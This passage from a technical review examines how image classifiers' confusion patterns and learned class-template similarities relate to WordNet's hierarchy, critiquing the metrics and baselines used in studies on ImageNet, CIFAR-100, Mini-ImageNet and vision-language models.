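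Alsallakh and colleagues used this by adding temporary outputs to AlexNet's layers that predicted an image's group, with three broad groups at the first layer and more at later ones. The share of images for which the network's top prediction was wrong fell from 42.6% to 34.3%. The groups clearly helped, but they had picked the ones each layer could separate best. Showing that the gain came from meaning would also require training a network with arbitrary groups of the same sizes.

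A block pattern is fairly weak evidence about WordNet as a whole. The 98% figure depends on a single division near the top of the hierarchy, so a hierarchy containing only "natural" and "artificial" would match it equally well. The figure doesn't show whether the classes WordNet places closest together within a block are the ones most often confused. Alsallakh and colleagues found the confusions outside the blocks more interesting, and many of these came from the class list itself. For example, "missile" and "projectile, missile" are separate classes on different branches.

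### Does closeness in meaning go with closeness in appearance?

Things of the same kind may look alike, which would explain the blocks. Deselaers and Ferrari (2011), in *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, tested this without using a classifier's errors. They took 9.4 million photographs from 14,791 classes and described each photograph with GIST, a list of 960 numbers that records the strength and direction of edges in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. They measured the visual distance between two classes as the average distance from the mean description of one class to the descriptions of the other's images.

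They measured distance in meaning with the Jiang-Conrath formula, but took the probability of a concept from its share of ImageNet's pictures instead of its frequency in text. On this scale, "carnivore" is 3.87 from "primate" and 9.04 from "fish". They left out pairs in which one class is an ancestor of the other, because in ImageNet the ancestor contains all the descendant's pictures, and this overlap would make the two look similar.

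Average visual distance rose steadily with distance in meaning. To see how much of this came from the surroundings, Deselaers and Ferrari repeated the measurement on objects cropped out of their photographs, which was possible for 548 classes. The two curves had different shapes:

| Jiang-Conrath distance | Whole photographs | Cropped objects |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 (dogs and horses) | Slower rise, since the backgrounds are often similar | Fast rise |
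| 10 to 20 (dogs and fish) | Continued rise, with more varied backgrounds | Slower rise |
| Above 20 (animals and artifacts) | Faster rise, since the settings are completely different | Hardly any further rise |

The last row matters most for classifiers. Beyond a certain distance in meaning, the objects all look about equally different, and mainly the backgrounds continue to diverge. A classifier normally sees the whole photograph, so the wide gap between animals and artifacts in the confusion matrices may be partly due to backgrounds such as grass, water and living rooms.

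These curves are averages over 100 bins of class pairs. An average can rise smoothly while individual pairs scatter widely around it, so the steady trend doesn't show how reliable WordNet would be for any particular pair. Measuring that requires a correlation over the individual pairs.

### The correlation on CIFAR-100

Brust and Denzler calculated one in *Not just a matter of semantics*, using all 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They used five WordNet measures of similarity and five visual ones so that the answer wouldn't depend on a single definition.

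The WordNet measures were:

- the number of links between two concepts;
- a version by Resnik that subtracts the links from twice the hierarchy's maximum depth;
- the number of ancestors two concepts share, divided by the number that either has, counting the concepts themselves (4/26, or 0.15, for the golden retriever and the garbage truck on the paths given earlier);
- a logarithmic measure of the ancestors they don't share;
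- the Jiang-Conrath distance, with information content calculated from the hierarchy.

Brust and Denzler used five visual measures. The first two compared images pixel by pixel, one by the squared difference and the other by the absolute difference. The third, the structural similarity index, also compares pixels but is designed to follow human vision more closely. The fourth was the distance between GIST descriptions. For each of these four, they compared every test image of one class with every test image of the other and took the average. The fifth was the symmetric confusion matrix of five ResNet-32 models, which are convolutional networks with 32 layers. They scaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, then averaged the five WordNet measures into one score and the five visual measures into another.

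They also built two baselines. The first equals 1 when the two classes are identical and 0 otherwise, so it represents only the knowledge that different classes look different. The second is the WordNet score with the class names shuffled.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| WordNet score and visual score | 0.23 |
| Same-class baseline and visual score | 0.17 |
| Visual score without the confusions, and confusions | 0.21 |
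| WordNet score and confusions | 0.39 |
| Same-class baseline and confusions | 0.21 |

The shuffled score had no significant correlation with the visual score. Brust and Denzler conclude that WordNet contains information about appearance and errors beyond the fact that classes differ.

WordNet predicted the network's confusions better (0.39) than the four image comparisons did (0.21). Brust and Denzler attribute this to the network's capacity for abstraction, which resembles the repeated abstraction in a taxonomy. The gap also reflects how crude the image comparisons are. Shifting a picture by one pixel can change its pixel distance to every other picture but rarely changes what it shows.

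#### Were identical pairs counted?

Brust and Denzler calculated everything over all 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations of classes, including the 100 that pair a class with itself. Without those 100, the same-class baseline would be zero for every pair, and a constant can't correlate with anything.

This makes the baseline's scores nearly automatic. Any measure without ties that ranks the 100 identical pairs above the other 9,900 has a correlation of 0.17 with the baseline, no matter how it orders the rest. The correlation for confusions is higher, at 0.21, because many pairs of classes are never confused and tie at zero. A tie among roughly two thirds of the pairs would be enough to produce that figure. So 0.21 mostly reflects the number of classes and the number of pairs that are never confused, and comparing 0.39 with it is less informative than it seems.

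We can estimate the correlations without pairs of identical classes from the published figures if we assume that these pairs rank at the top of both lists. The correlation between WordNet and confusions would drop only from 0.39 to about 0.37, and the one between WordNet and visual similarity from 0.23 to about 0.2. The main result therefore doesn't depend on identical pairs. The evidence from shuffling is weaker, since Brust and Denzler report a single result for the shuffled score and not the spread over many shuffles.

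#### What a correlation of 0.39 can explain

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. This is about 15% for a correlation of 0.39 and about 5% for 0.23. By this measure, WordNet leaves most of the order in the confusion matrix unexplained.

But the standard is misleading for a confusion matrix that is mostly zeros. Suppose 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five, the classifier's errors never leave the group, and all confusions within a group are equally common. If WordNet ranks every pair from the same group above every other pair, it identifies the confused pairs perfectly. Yet the rank correlation, computed without the diagonal, is only 0.34. It is low because the other 96% of pairs all tie at zero confusion, while WordNet still ranks some of them above others, such as fork and whale above or below fork and lion.

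A correlation near 0.4 could reflect either a strong tendency for errors to stay among closely related classes or a weaker tendency spread over many pairs of classes. The coefficient alone can't distinguish the two, so it's better to report it with a direct measure, such as the share of errors that fall on the ten classes most similar to the correct one.

The clearest exceptions, where WordNet and the visual score differed most, were three pairs that each combined "forest" with an animal that people tend to photograph in front of trees.

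### More accurate and more recent models

Evidence from more accurate classifiers suggests that errors still go mostly to related classes, so the pattern is probably not limited to old networks that make many errors, such as ResNet-32 and AlexNet. However, the measurements differ and don't all move in the same direction.

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, sorted the errors of 962 models by likely cause. They built on *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), in which a panel of experts manually reviewed the remaining mistakes of two very accurate models. To automate the review, Peychev and colleagues put most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 161 groups of similar classes. Mistaking a French horn for a cornet, another brass instrument, counts as an error within a group.

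Errors within the same group made up as much as 88% of the mistakes on organisms and 50% of those on artifacts, depending on the model and excluding answers that were wrong only because of the labels. Even in the largest group, which has 31 classes, a uniformly random error would stay within the group only about 3% of the time. However, Peychev and colleagues based the groups on which classes an untrained person could reasonably confuse, not on WordNet. The groups therefore reflect both meaning and appearance, and the expected confusions are partly built into the test.

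Across the 962 models, the share of errors with no such explanation fell quickly as accuracy rose. At the same accuracy, the share was lower for models trained on larger collections of images.

Filus and Żarski found a slightly different trend when they followed six networks through 400 epochs of training on Mini-ImageNet. These included convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. The agreement between confusions and WordNet rose steeply, peaked around epoch 25, and then levelled off or declined. After the peak, the remaining errors were on average a little further from the true class in WordNet. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100.

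Part of the decline occurs because Filus and Żarski measured agreement with cosine similarity, which falls as the confusion matrix empties, and an accurate network leaves most cells empty. But a second measure, calculated only from the errors, also declined. Their explanation is that the network has by then stopped making the easy mistakes between similar classes. The remaining errors come from unusual pictures, such as a dog hidden in a box, pictures of several objects, and a few wrong labels.

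The two results can both be true. Peychev and colleagues accept any class that is visible in the picture. If a photograph labeled "ox" also shows a barn, they count "barn" as correct, even though it is far from "ox" in WordNet. Such missing labels explained up to 60% of some models' apparent mistakes. Filus and Żarski used one label per image, so they count these answers as errors, and the answers make up a larger share of the errors as real mistakes become rarer. They also followed single networks over time on a small dataset, whereas Peychev and colleagues compared finished models. The tendency to confuse related classes persists as accuracy rises, but WordNet distance on single labels becomes a worse measure of it.

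Multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in words, need a different test because they don't produce a score for every class. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave five of these models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, ImageNet photographs with four possible answers each. The wrong answers were either random classes or classes that EVA-02, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet, often confuses with the right one. Accuracy was 10–15% lower with the easily confused classes than with the random ones.

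Some of what confuses conventional classifiers thus also confuses multimodal models. Earlier researchers had tried wrong options close in meaning to the right answer and reported only a slight drop. Kisel and colleagues chose options the same way and found a larger drop for newer models. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is no longer among the strongest models, so these figures don't show how large the effect is today.

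*AnchorScore* (2026) reports a negative result for a stricter version of the idea. It compares the symmetric confusion matrix of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to those of several multimodal models on eight classes of teacher behaviour. The models tended to find the same classes hard, but they didn't confuse the same pairs. This doesn't contradict the multiple-choice result, because random ImageNet options are nearly always unrelated to the picture, so EVA-02's errors were compared with a very easy baseline. The eight teacher behaviours are all of one kind, so this test covers only fine distinctions, and a moderate correlation is hard to detect with 28 pairs.

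Satellite images provide weaker support. In *DOFA-CLIP* (2025), a model of the same general type as CLIP mostly confused classes that are close in meaning or hard for people to distinguish, such as annual and permanent crops, or a mine and a quarry. This finding comes from inspecting the confusion matrices of eight datasets, without a correlation or a shuffled baseline. The confused classes also include ships, harbours and ferry terminals, which are related but not similar, and a hierarchy like WordNet would put a ship far from a harbour.

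### Predicting a particular error, and explaining it

A correlation describes errors that have already happened. To test whether similarity predicts errors, one has to rank the classes first and then check where the wrong answers fall. The errors-only measure of Filus and Żarski comes close to this. For each true class, it ranks all the classes by path similarity and records the position of the wrong answer. At the end of training, wrong answers were on average about a quarter of the way down the list, whereas random errors would average about halfway.

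With 99 wrong classes, a quarter of the way down the ranking is about 25th place. The average combines many near misses with a few very distant errors, so the typical mistake is probably closer than that. Even so, WordNet is much more useful for ruling out implausible errors than for predicting the actual one, and ties between classes make that prediction harder. Another classifier's confusion matrix or the similarities in a network's own weights may predict the specific class better.

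Even if closeness in meaning predicts confusions, it may not cause them. Classes that are close in meaning tend to share shapes, colours and backgrounds, and any of these could produce the confusion. People also find these classes hard to label, so some confusions may come from wrong labels. Separating these causes requires changing one while holding the others fixed.

Alsallakh and colleagues tested the role of colour by converting ImageNet's test photographs to greyscale and giving them to GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on colour pictures. The conversion doesn't change any class's position in WordNet. If closeness in meaning determined which classes the network confused, it might make more errors on the greyscale photographs, but it should still confuse related classes.

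When the pictures were converted to greyscale, group-level accuracy fell by 60 percentage points for fruit, 43 for vegetables and 67 for dishes. The network now mostly mistook food for tableware, cookware, containers, fungi or fish. Accuracy hardly changed for groups whose training pictures came in many colours, such as electronic equipment and wheeled vehicles. Alsallakh and colleagues also found units inside the network that responded strongly to both wheeled vehicles and mammals, apparently because they detected a pose common to the two.

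GoogLeNet had therefore relied largely on colour to tell fruit from crockery. Its errors had followed the WordNet hierarchy because these two branches happen to differ in colour in ordinary photographs. When colour was removed, its errors crossed between the branches.

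## Comparing WordNet with the similarities a network has learned

GoogLeNet grouped classes partly by colour, which nobody could have predicted from WordNet. Researchers can also use a network's weights to measure how similar it treats classes as being, without running it on any images, and compare the results with WordNet and the confusion matrix. Unlike the confusion matrix, this measure doesn't rely on errors, which become scarcer as the network becomes more accurate.

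### Class templates and cosine similarity

The final layer of a classifier stores one class template $w_c$ for each class and scores an image's features $h$ by $w_c \cdot h + b_c$. Filus and colleagues measure the similarity of two classes by the cosine of the angle between their templates:

$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 if the templates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Mopuri and colleagues had already compared networks' learned similarities with WordNet, and found that the dog breeds, which form a block of high similarity in WordNet, are also highly similar in the networks.

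The method works because similar templates produce similar scores. Suppose two templates have the same length $r$ and their classes have the same constant $b$. Then the difference between their scores on any image is at most

$$\lVert h\rVert\, r\,\sqrt{2-2\cos(i,j)}.$$

At a cosine of 0.9, this limit is about a third of its value at a cosine of 0. An image that scores high for one class must then score fairly high for the other, so the network can misclassify a photograph that is only slightly unusual.

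Training also tends to give similar templates to classes whose images have similar features. With the standard loss, the basic update after one training image is

$$w_c \leftarrow w_c + \eta\,(y_c - p_c)\,h,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, $p_c$ is the probability the network gave class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. The true class's template moves towards the image's features. Every other template moves away from them, by an amount that depends on how much probability the network wrongly gave that class. If retrievers and huskies produce similar features, their templates move in similar directions.

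A high cosine doesn't show which features the two classes share. Bykov, Kopf and Höhne (2023) warn that a network's representations of two classes can also be similar because of something incidental, such as a shared background. The cosines can also change when the predictions don't. Adding the same vector to every template changes the cosines, but it shifts all the scores for an image by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore have different template similarities.

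Filus and Żarski checked the templates against images, using a small convolutional network called MobileNetV2. At several points in training, they averaged the features of each class's photographs, computed the cosines between these averages, and compared them with the cosines between templates. To measure agreement, they scaled both sets of cosines to run from 0 to 1 and took the cosine between the two sets, which was between 0.92 and 0.95. This measure gives high scores even to unrelated data, about 0.75 for two sets of values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The result still supports using templates as a shortcut, at least for this network.

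### From similarities to trees

Filus and colleagues turn the similarities into graphs. Each class is a point, and an edge between two points carries the similarity of the two classes. They build three graphs over the same classes:

- the WordNet graph, with path, Wu-Palmer or Leacock-Chodorow similarity on its edges;
- the weights graph, with the cosine between templates;
- the confusion graph, with the symmetric confusion rate.

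At this stage nearly every class is connected to every other, so the graphs differ only in the numbers on their edges. Filus and colleagues keep the strongest edges in two steps. They first use a clustering algorithm to divide the classes into groups of similar classes. They tried Louvain, affinity propagation, OPTICS and HDBSCAN. Then they reduce each group to a maximum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all its classes without loops and has the highest total similarity. To find it, they go through the edges from strongest to weakest and keep each one unless it would close a loop.

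A tree over 100 classes has 99 edges, out of 4,950 possible pairs. Splitting it into clusters removes one edge for each cluster after the first, so 15 clusters leave 85 edges. All the later measurements by Filus and colleagues depend on these 85 edges, about 2% of the pairs.

Similarity Depth (SD) is the average depth in WordNet of the least common subsumers of the connected classes:

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(a,b)\in E} d(\text{LCS}(a,b)),$$

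where $E$ is the set of edges. It is high if the classes that the network treats as most similar also share a specific ancestor in WordNet.

Similarity Graph Compliance (SGC) is the share of edges in one graph that also appear in another:

$$\text{SGC}(S,T) = \frac{|E_S \cap E_T|}{|E_S|}.$$

If $S$ is the weights graph and $T$ the confusion graph, compliance is the share of the strongest learned similarities that also appear among the strongest confusions. Swapping $S$ and $T$ gives the share of the strongest confusions that the learned similarities can explain. A looser version, extended compliance, counts an edge in $S$ as a match if any path connects its two classes in $T$, that is, if they are in the same cluster of $T$.

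### A four-class example

The two dogs and two trucks from the earlier toy confusion matrix are enough to calculate both measures. The confusion rates below come from that matrix, and the cosines are invented.

| Pair | LCS and its level | Template cosine | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever and husky | Dog, 14 | 0.70 | 16% |
| Garbage truck and fire engine | Truck, 11 | 0.55 | 14% |
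| Golden retriever and garbage truck | Whole, 4 | 0.12 | 3.5% |
| Golden retriever and fire engine | Whole, 4 | 0.05 | 3% |
| Husky and garbage truck | Whole, 4 | 0.08 | 4% |
| Husky and fire engine | Whole, 4 | 0.10 | 4.5% |

Without clustering, each tree needs three edges. Both trees connect the two dogs and the two trucks. To join the dogs to the trucks, the weights tree uses the retriever and the garbage truck (0.12), while the confusion tree uses the husky and the fire engine (4.5%). The depth is the same for both:

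$$\text{SD} = \frac{14+11+4}{3} \approx 9.7.$$

Two of the three edges match, so compliance is 67% in both directions. The third doesn't match because the tree has to include one of four similarities that are all weak and nearly equal.

Suppose a clustering algorithm splits the weights graph into dogs and trucks and leaves the confusion graph whole. The weights graph loses its weakest edge, and its depth rises to $(14+11)/2 = 12.5$ although the network hasn't changed. Compliance from weights to confusions rises to 100%, since both remaining edges are in the confusion tree. Compliance from confusions to weights stays at 67%.

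Both measures have a chance level above zero. If we shuffle the class names on a tree, every pair is equally likely to end up connected, so the expected depth is the average over all pairs, here $(14+11+4\times4)/6 \approx 6.8$. The expected compliance between two unrelated three-edge trees is 50%. With 100 classes it would be 2%, so a high compliance would be much more informative. Extended compliance has a higher chance level. If the target graph has three equal clusters, about a third of random pairs fall in the same one, and with a single cluster the score is always 100%.

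### Depth on Mini-ImageNet

Filus and colleagues applied the measures to eight networks trained on the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet. They also tested CLIP and DINOv2, which were not trained as classifiers; DINOv2 learns from images without labels. These two models have no class templates, so the team used the average features of each class's images instead.

| Graph | No clustering | Louvain | Affinity propagation | HDBSCAN |
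|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet (Wu-Palmer) | 8.56 | 8.65 | 9.05 | 8.56 |
| ViT-B | 7.64 | 7.70 | 7.41 | 7.44 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 7.62 | 7.61 | 7.68 | 7.34 |
| Swin | 7.58 | 7.65 | 7.66 | 7.39 |
| MobileNetV2 | 7.34 | 7.32 | 7.47 | 7.36 |
| ConvNeXt | 7.33 | 7.51 | 7.29 | 7.33 |
| ResNet152 | 7.29 | 7.57 | 7.20 | 7.27 |
| DenseNet121 | 7.13 | 7.36 | 6.66 | 7.20 |
| MaxViT | 7.08 | 7.43 | 7.12 | 6.68 |
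| DINOv2 | 7.68 | 7.75 | 7.60 | 7.68 |
| CLIP | 7.82 | 7.79 | 7.87 | 7.62 |

The WordNet graphs score between 8.4 and 9.1 across all similarity measures and clustering methods, which is roughly an upper bound for the networks. The eight supervised networks score between 6.7 and 7.7, and DINOv2 and CLIP score between about 7.5 and 7.9. OPTICS put all the classes in a single cluster for seven of the eight networks, so those seven networks got the same values as with no clustering.

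Filus and colleagues conclude that the networks' similarities are specific, because WordNet levels 7 to 9 contain fairly narrow concepts. That is true for a coral reef, where level 7 is "reef", but level 7 is only "animal" for a golden retriever and "container" for a garbage truck. The average also doesn't show how widely the edges' levels vary. A graph with half its edges at level 4 and half at level 11 would average 7.5.

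Dogs affect the average particularly strongly because any two breeds meet at level 14 or deeper. If a network connects a dog to an artifact instead of another dog, that edge's level drops from at least 14 to 4, and the average over 99 edges falls by at least 0.1. Without clustering, the best and worst supervised networks differ by 0.56, which five or six such edges would account for.

The published results also lack a random baseline, which would be easy to calculate as the average LCS depth over all 4,950 pairs. For a rough estimate, we can use a made-up dataset of 40 animal classes and 60 artifact classes. Nearly half of its pairs would combine an animal with an artifact and meet at level 4. If pairs of animals averaged level 10 and pairs of artifacts 6.5, the baseline would be about 5.8. On those assumptions, a network's score of 7.3 would be a little more than halfway from the baseline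 to the WordNet graph's 8.6. This suggests real agreement with WordNet, but much less than comparing 7.3 with 8.6 seems to imply.

DINOv2, which was trained without class labels, produced a deeper graph than all eight supervised networks under three of the table's four settings, and a deeper one than six of them under the fourth (affinity propagation). Its training was much broader than theirs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels. The result does show that a model can learn similarities like WordNet's from images alone.

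### Does greater depth make errors easier to explain?

Filus and colleagues also claim that networks with a higher Similarity Depth make errors that are easier to explain. They plotted compliance against depth and described the relationship as proportional, especially for the share of learned similarities that appear among the confusions. If this is right, a developer could estimate from the weights alone how predictable a network's errors will be.

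The evidence is thin, a visible trend in scatter plots for which Filus and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. With eight independent networks, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.71 to pass the usual 5% significance test. Without clustering, the networks also span barely half a level, and it's unclear how much of that range would remain if each network were trained several times from different random starting weights.

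The choice of clustering method affects depth more than the choice of network does. MaxViT's depth varies by 0.75 between methods, while the best and worst networks differ by 0.56 without clustering. MobileNetV2 ranks last under Louvain but third under affinity propagation and HDBSCAN. Filus and colleagues recommend affinity propagation partly because it increases depth, but it did so for only four of the eight supervised networks.

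Even a solid correlation might not mean that the depth of the network's similarities affects its errors. The tests on CIFAR-100 showed that confusions follow WordNet to some extent, so a weights graph that resembles WordNet more closely will tend to overlap more with the confusions either way. Overall accuracy could also affect both measures.

A better test would fix the clustering method in advance, compare every score with the scores from shuffled class names, and include many more networks. *How CNNs and ViTs Perceive Similarities Between Categories* (Filus and Domanska, 2025) compared the learned similarities of 42 trained models, so a larger test is practical. For now, it's reasonable to believe that template similarities help predict which classes a network will confuse, but not that Similarity Depth indicates how well they will predict this.

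### How the similarities develop during training

Filus and Żarski tracked both the errors and the templates of their six Mini-ImageNet networks. After each epoch, they compared the template similarities with WordNet's path similarities and recorded how close each class was to the 5% of classes most similar to it.

In the first phase, called a surge, related classes moved closer together. The similarity between the closest classes peaked at around epoch 15 in the convolutional networks and epoch 40 in the transformers. Agreement with WordNet rose most steeply in the first 25 epochs. By epoch 5, the templates of ResNet18, a convolutional network, formed visible blocks for animals and artifacts, while those of the transformer SwinV2 hardly did. By epoch 200, the templates of the two networks had almost the same structure.

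In the second phase, refinement, the closest templates moved apart again and agreement with WordNet fell slightly. In the third, the similarities stayed roughly constant. Accuracy rose most over the first 50 to 100 epochs, so the networks kept improving at telling classes apart after their agreement with WordNet had peaked.

The update rule for templates may explain why the first two phases happen in this order. At the start, the network spreads its probability widely, so training mainly pulls each template towards its own class's images. Dog breeds share many features, so their templates move together. Later, most of the probability given to wrong classes goes to similar ones. A photograph of a retriever then pushes the husky template away much harder than it pushes the garbage truck template. Filus and Żarski also suggest that the networks separate similar classes to reduce confusion, and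 add that the later similarities may reflect relations missing from WordNet's hierarchy. For instance, in networks trained to find objects in everyday scenes, the templates for fire hydrants and road signs were grouped with those for vehicles.

The confusions took longer than the templates to develop a clear structure. They matched the templates best around epoch 25, and most errors continued to fall on classes with similar templates. This pattern depends on the network having learned its task. Filus and Żarski also trained a transformer with far too high a learning rate, and ranked the classes by similarity using either WordNet or the network's own templates. In both rankings, its wrong answers were on average about halfway down the list, as random answers would be.

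A separate experiment shows that fitting an arbitrary set of labels isn't enough to make a network agree with human categories. Dharmaretnam, Foster and Fyshe (2021), in *Words as a window*, compared networks with embeddings learned from text. For two classes at a time, they checked whether each class's pattern of similarities in the network matched its own pattern in the text embeddings better than the other class's. Random matching would succeed half the time. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, the success rate rose within the first few epochs, starting with the early layers.

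They then shuffled the labels and trained the network until it got 99.9% of the training images right. It had memorised the images, and its accuracy on new ones was about 1%, no better than guessing. Its similarities matched the text embeddings poorly throughout. Random labels don't give a network a consistent pattern to learn from.

### Agreement across all the layers of a network

Templates describe only the final layer. An earlier study, *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics* (Garcia-Gasulla, Ayguadé and colleagues, 2016), used 27 layers of GoogLeNet. The researchers ran 20,000 ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded more than a million values for each. They averaged these values over the 11 to 32 photographs of each class and scaled each layer separately, which gave one vector per class.

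For each of the 1,000 classes, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues ranked the other 999 by the cosine between vectors and again by WordNet similarity. Most of the rank correlations were between 0.4 and 0.6. Across nine versions of six WordNet measures, the average correlation ranged from 0.44 for Jiang-Conrath to 0.49 for Resnik similarity. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose how to average and scale the values partly by which method gave the highest correlations.

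The average correlation was 0.36 with only the bottom layers, 0.41 with only the top layers, and 0.46 with either the middle layers alone or all the layers. The bottom layers respond to relatively simple patterns, so much of the agreement with WordNet doesn't require the network's most abstract features. The top layers may do worse than the middle ones because training optimises them to separate even closely related classes.

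When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues plotted the classes in two dimensions, a visible gap separated nearly all living things from the other classes. The exceptions included the lobster, the dragonfly and the baseball player. The 118 dog breeds also formed a recognisable cluster, despite the differences between breeds such as the Chihuahua and the Great Dane.

### Hierarchies in vision-language models

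Models such as CLIP embed images and text in the same space, so researchers can compare the similarities learned from photographs with those learned from words. In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) extracted a class tree from each of 13 such models on four datasets. They averaged the embeddings of each class's images, text descriptions or both, then repeatedly merged the two closest groups until one remained. Each merge created a parent, which they named after the WordNet concept with the closest embedding.

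The trees made from text matched three other hand-built hierarchies of concepts better than the trees made from images did, but only by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a spread of 0.032. The difference in accuracy was much larger. Classifying images by the nearest class embedding was right 74% of the time with embeddings made from images and 52% of the time with embeddings made from text.

Schwalbe and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to have trees that matched the human hierarchies less well. The correlations were weak to moderate, between about −0.2 and −0.45 depending on the hierarchy. Accuracy fell more clearly when they altered a tree directly, by training a small network to rearrange the embeddings so that two CIFAR-10 classes swapped places. For one CLIP model, accuracy with image-based class embeddings fell from 96% to 86%.

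To test whether the trees reflect how the models classify, Schwalbe and colleagues started each image at the top of a tree and moved it to the closer of two branches at each step until it reached a class. This gave 94% of the models' ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 26% on ImageNet. Part of the drop comes from the number of steps. Separating 1,000 classes takes about ten two-way choices in a row, and being right 84% of the time at each would give an accuracy of about 18%, which matches the accuracy they found on ImageNet. But the images also tended to go wrong early, after following only 39% of the correct route on average. An average embedding seems to represent a broad group such as "animal" poorly, even when the model rarely confuses animals with artifacts.

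#### Similarity without levels

A tree of similar classes doesn't show that a model represents some concepts as more general than others. Several vision-language models are designed to represent generality using hyperbolic space, a curved space that expands rapidly away from its centre, much as a tree branches out from its root. General concepts should lie near the centre and specific ones further out. Kim and colleagues audited three families of these models, MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP, to see whether their concepts are arranged this way.

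Curvature distorted distances in the trained models by at most 2.2%, so the space was almost flat. The angles between the models' embeddings of the CIFAR-100 labels did correlate with WordNet distances. For the medium-sized models, the correlation was 0.37 for ordinary CLIP and between about 0.46 and 0.51 for the hyperbolic models. These correlations account for 14% to 26% of the variation in WordNet distance. Adding the difference in distance from the centre raised that share by at most 0.3 percentage points.

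Kim and colleagues then paired each CIFAR-100 class with its broader group and checked whether the class lay further from the centre than the group did. None of the released models did detectably better on the true pairs than on shuffled ones. The test could have missed a small effect, because it could reliably detect only an excess of about 13.5 percentage points or more, and the largest observed difference was about 5. In another test, moving through the embeddings recovered some order from specific to general within the correct branch of WordNet, but not across the full hierarchy.

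Part of the problem came from a training loss that is meant to place each specific concept inside a more general concept's cone. Lowering the curvature widens the cones until they contain almost anything in front of them, which satisfies the loss without teaching the model any hierarchical order. Removing this loss slowed the fall in curvature but didn't stop it.

The levels in the Similarity Depth formula come entirely from WordNet, and the network determines only which pairs of classes count as similar. A high score therefore shows that a network's most similar classes share specific ancestors in WordNet, but not that the network has any representation of "dog" above "retriever" and "husky".

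### Where the findings agree

In these studies, networks learn similarities that partly match WordNet, even when trained without it. The correlations with WordNet are 0.44 to 0.49 for GoogLeNet and 0.37 to 0.51 for the vision-language models, similar to the 0.39 between WordNet and confusions on CIFAR-100. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues averaged over separate rankings for each class, while Kim and colleagues compared label embeddings over all pairs. But all of the correlations leave most of the variation unexplained.

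They also give little reason to use agreement with WordNet as a general measure of quality. Filus and Żarski found that four networks with almost the same accuracy differed in how well their similarities matched WordNet, and they suggest using such differences to choose between equally accurate models. That makes sense if you want errors to stay among related classes, though measuring the errors directly would be safer. The rankings depend on the measure, too. CLIP has a deeper graph than DINOv2 in three of the four settings in the table, but when Filus and Żarski compared all pairs of classes, DINOv2 matched WordNet slightly better, at 0.85 against 0.82.

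## Finding the cause of errors between unrelated classes

When a network confuses unrelated classes, such as a mushroom and a coral reef, the cause may lie in the network, the photograph, the label or WordNet itself. Finding it takes more investigation than explaining a confusion between two breeds of dog, which usually has an obvious cause.

Class templates help to find pairs worth investigating. A suspicious pair has very similar templates but shares only a very general ancestor in WordNet. The threshold for "very similar" depends on the network. In GoogLeNet, Mopuri and colleagues found that 95% of the cosines between templates are below 0.1, so a cosine of 0.2 is unusual. The remaining 5% is still about 25,000 pairs, and many of these are close relatives such as dog breeds, which the WordNet condition rules out. The level of the LCS is a safer guide for this than a cut-off on Wu-Palmer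 similarity, which can miss good candidates such as brain coral and jackfruit, which score 0.46.

Once a pair has been singled out, there are six main explanations to consider:

| Possible cause | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| Shared shape, texture or colour | The objects look alike even without their surroundings |
| Shared background | The objects look different, but their settings look alike |
| Two objects in one photograph | The predicted object is visible beside the labelled one |
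| An object outside the class list | A visible object has no class of its own but resembles the predicted class |
| Wrong or ambiguous label | Many different networks reject the label, or both class definitions fit the object |
| Misplaced synset | The objects are of the same kind, and another hierarchy puts them close together |

A misplaced synset is the easiest cause to check because it requires no photographs. WordNet lists the rock beauty under "butterflyfish", but Peychev and colleagues point out that it belongs to the angelfish family. Distances can mislead even when every synset is in a defensible place. A goblet and a vase are four levels below their nearest shared ancestor, yet the reviewers in *When does dough become a bagel?* attributed a confusion between them to a fine distinction between similar objects.

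### Supporting images

Filus and colleagues look for the other causes in the training photographs. For two linked classes, they run every training image of the first class through the network and calculate the cosine between its features and the template of the second class. The images with the highest and lowest values support the link most and least, respectively. They repeat this with the classes swapped, which gives four images for a person to compare. Anything that appears in both of the images that most support the link, but in neither of the two that least support it, is a possible cause.

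In EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, this method gave a plausible explanation for the link between "coral reef" and "rock beauty", whose LCS is only "object". The images that supported the link least were a reef photographed from a distance and a fish out of water. Filus and colleagues infer that the network treats the classes as similar because reefs and these fish often appear in the same photographs.

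The images fit that explanation, but they also fit others. A distant view of a reef shows neither fish nor the close-up texture of coral, so the link could come from either. The fish may not even be rock beauties. Peychev and colleagues show an ImageNet photo labelled "coral reef" that a classifier assigned to "rock beauty". The photo contains two blue-cheeked butterflyfish, a species without a class in ImageNet-1K. The classifier apparently responded to the fish and gave the closest available class, which is a much more reasonable mistake than taking a reef for a fish.

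The same network also linked "coral reef" to "bolete", a kind of mushroom. Filus and colleagues think the most likely cause is visual resemblance, since boletes and corals both often grow in clusters. If they are right, photographs of single boletes should be much further from the reef template than photographs of clusters. This would be easy to check across the whole class, but they don't report doing so.

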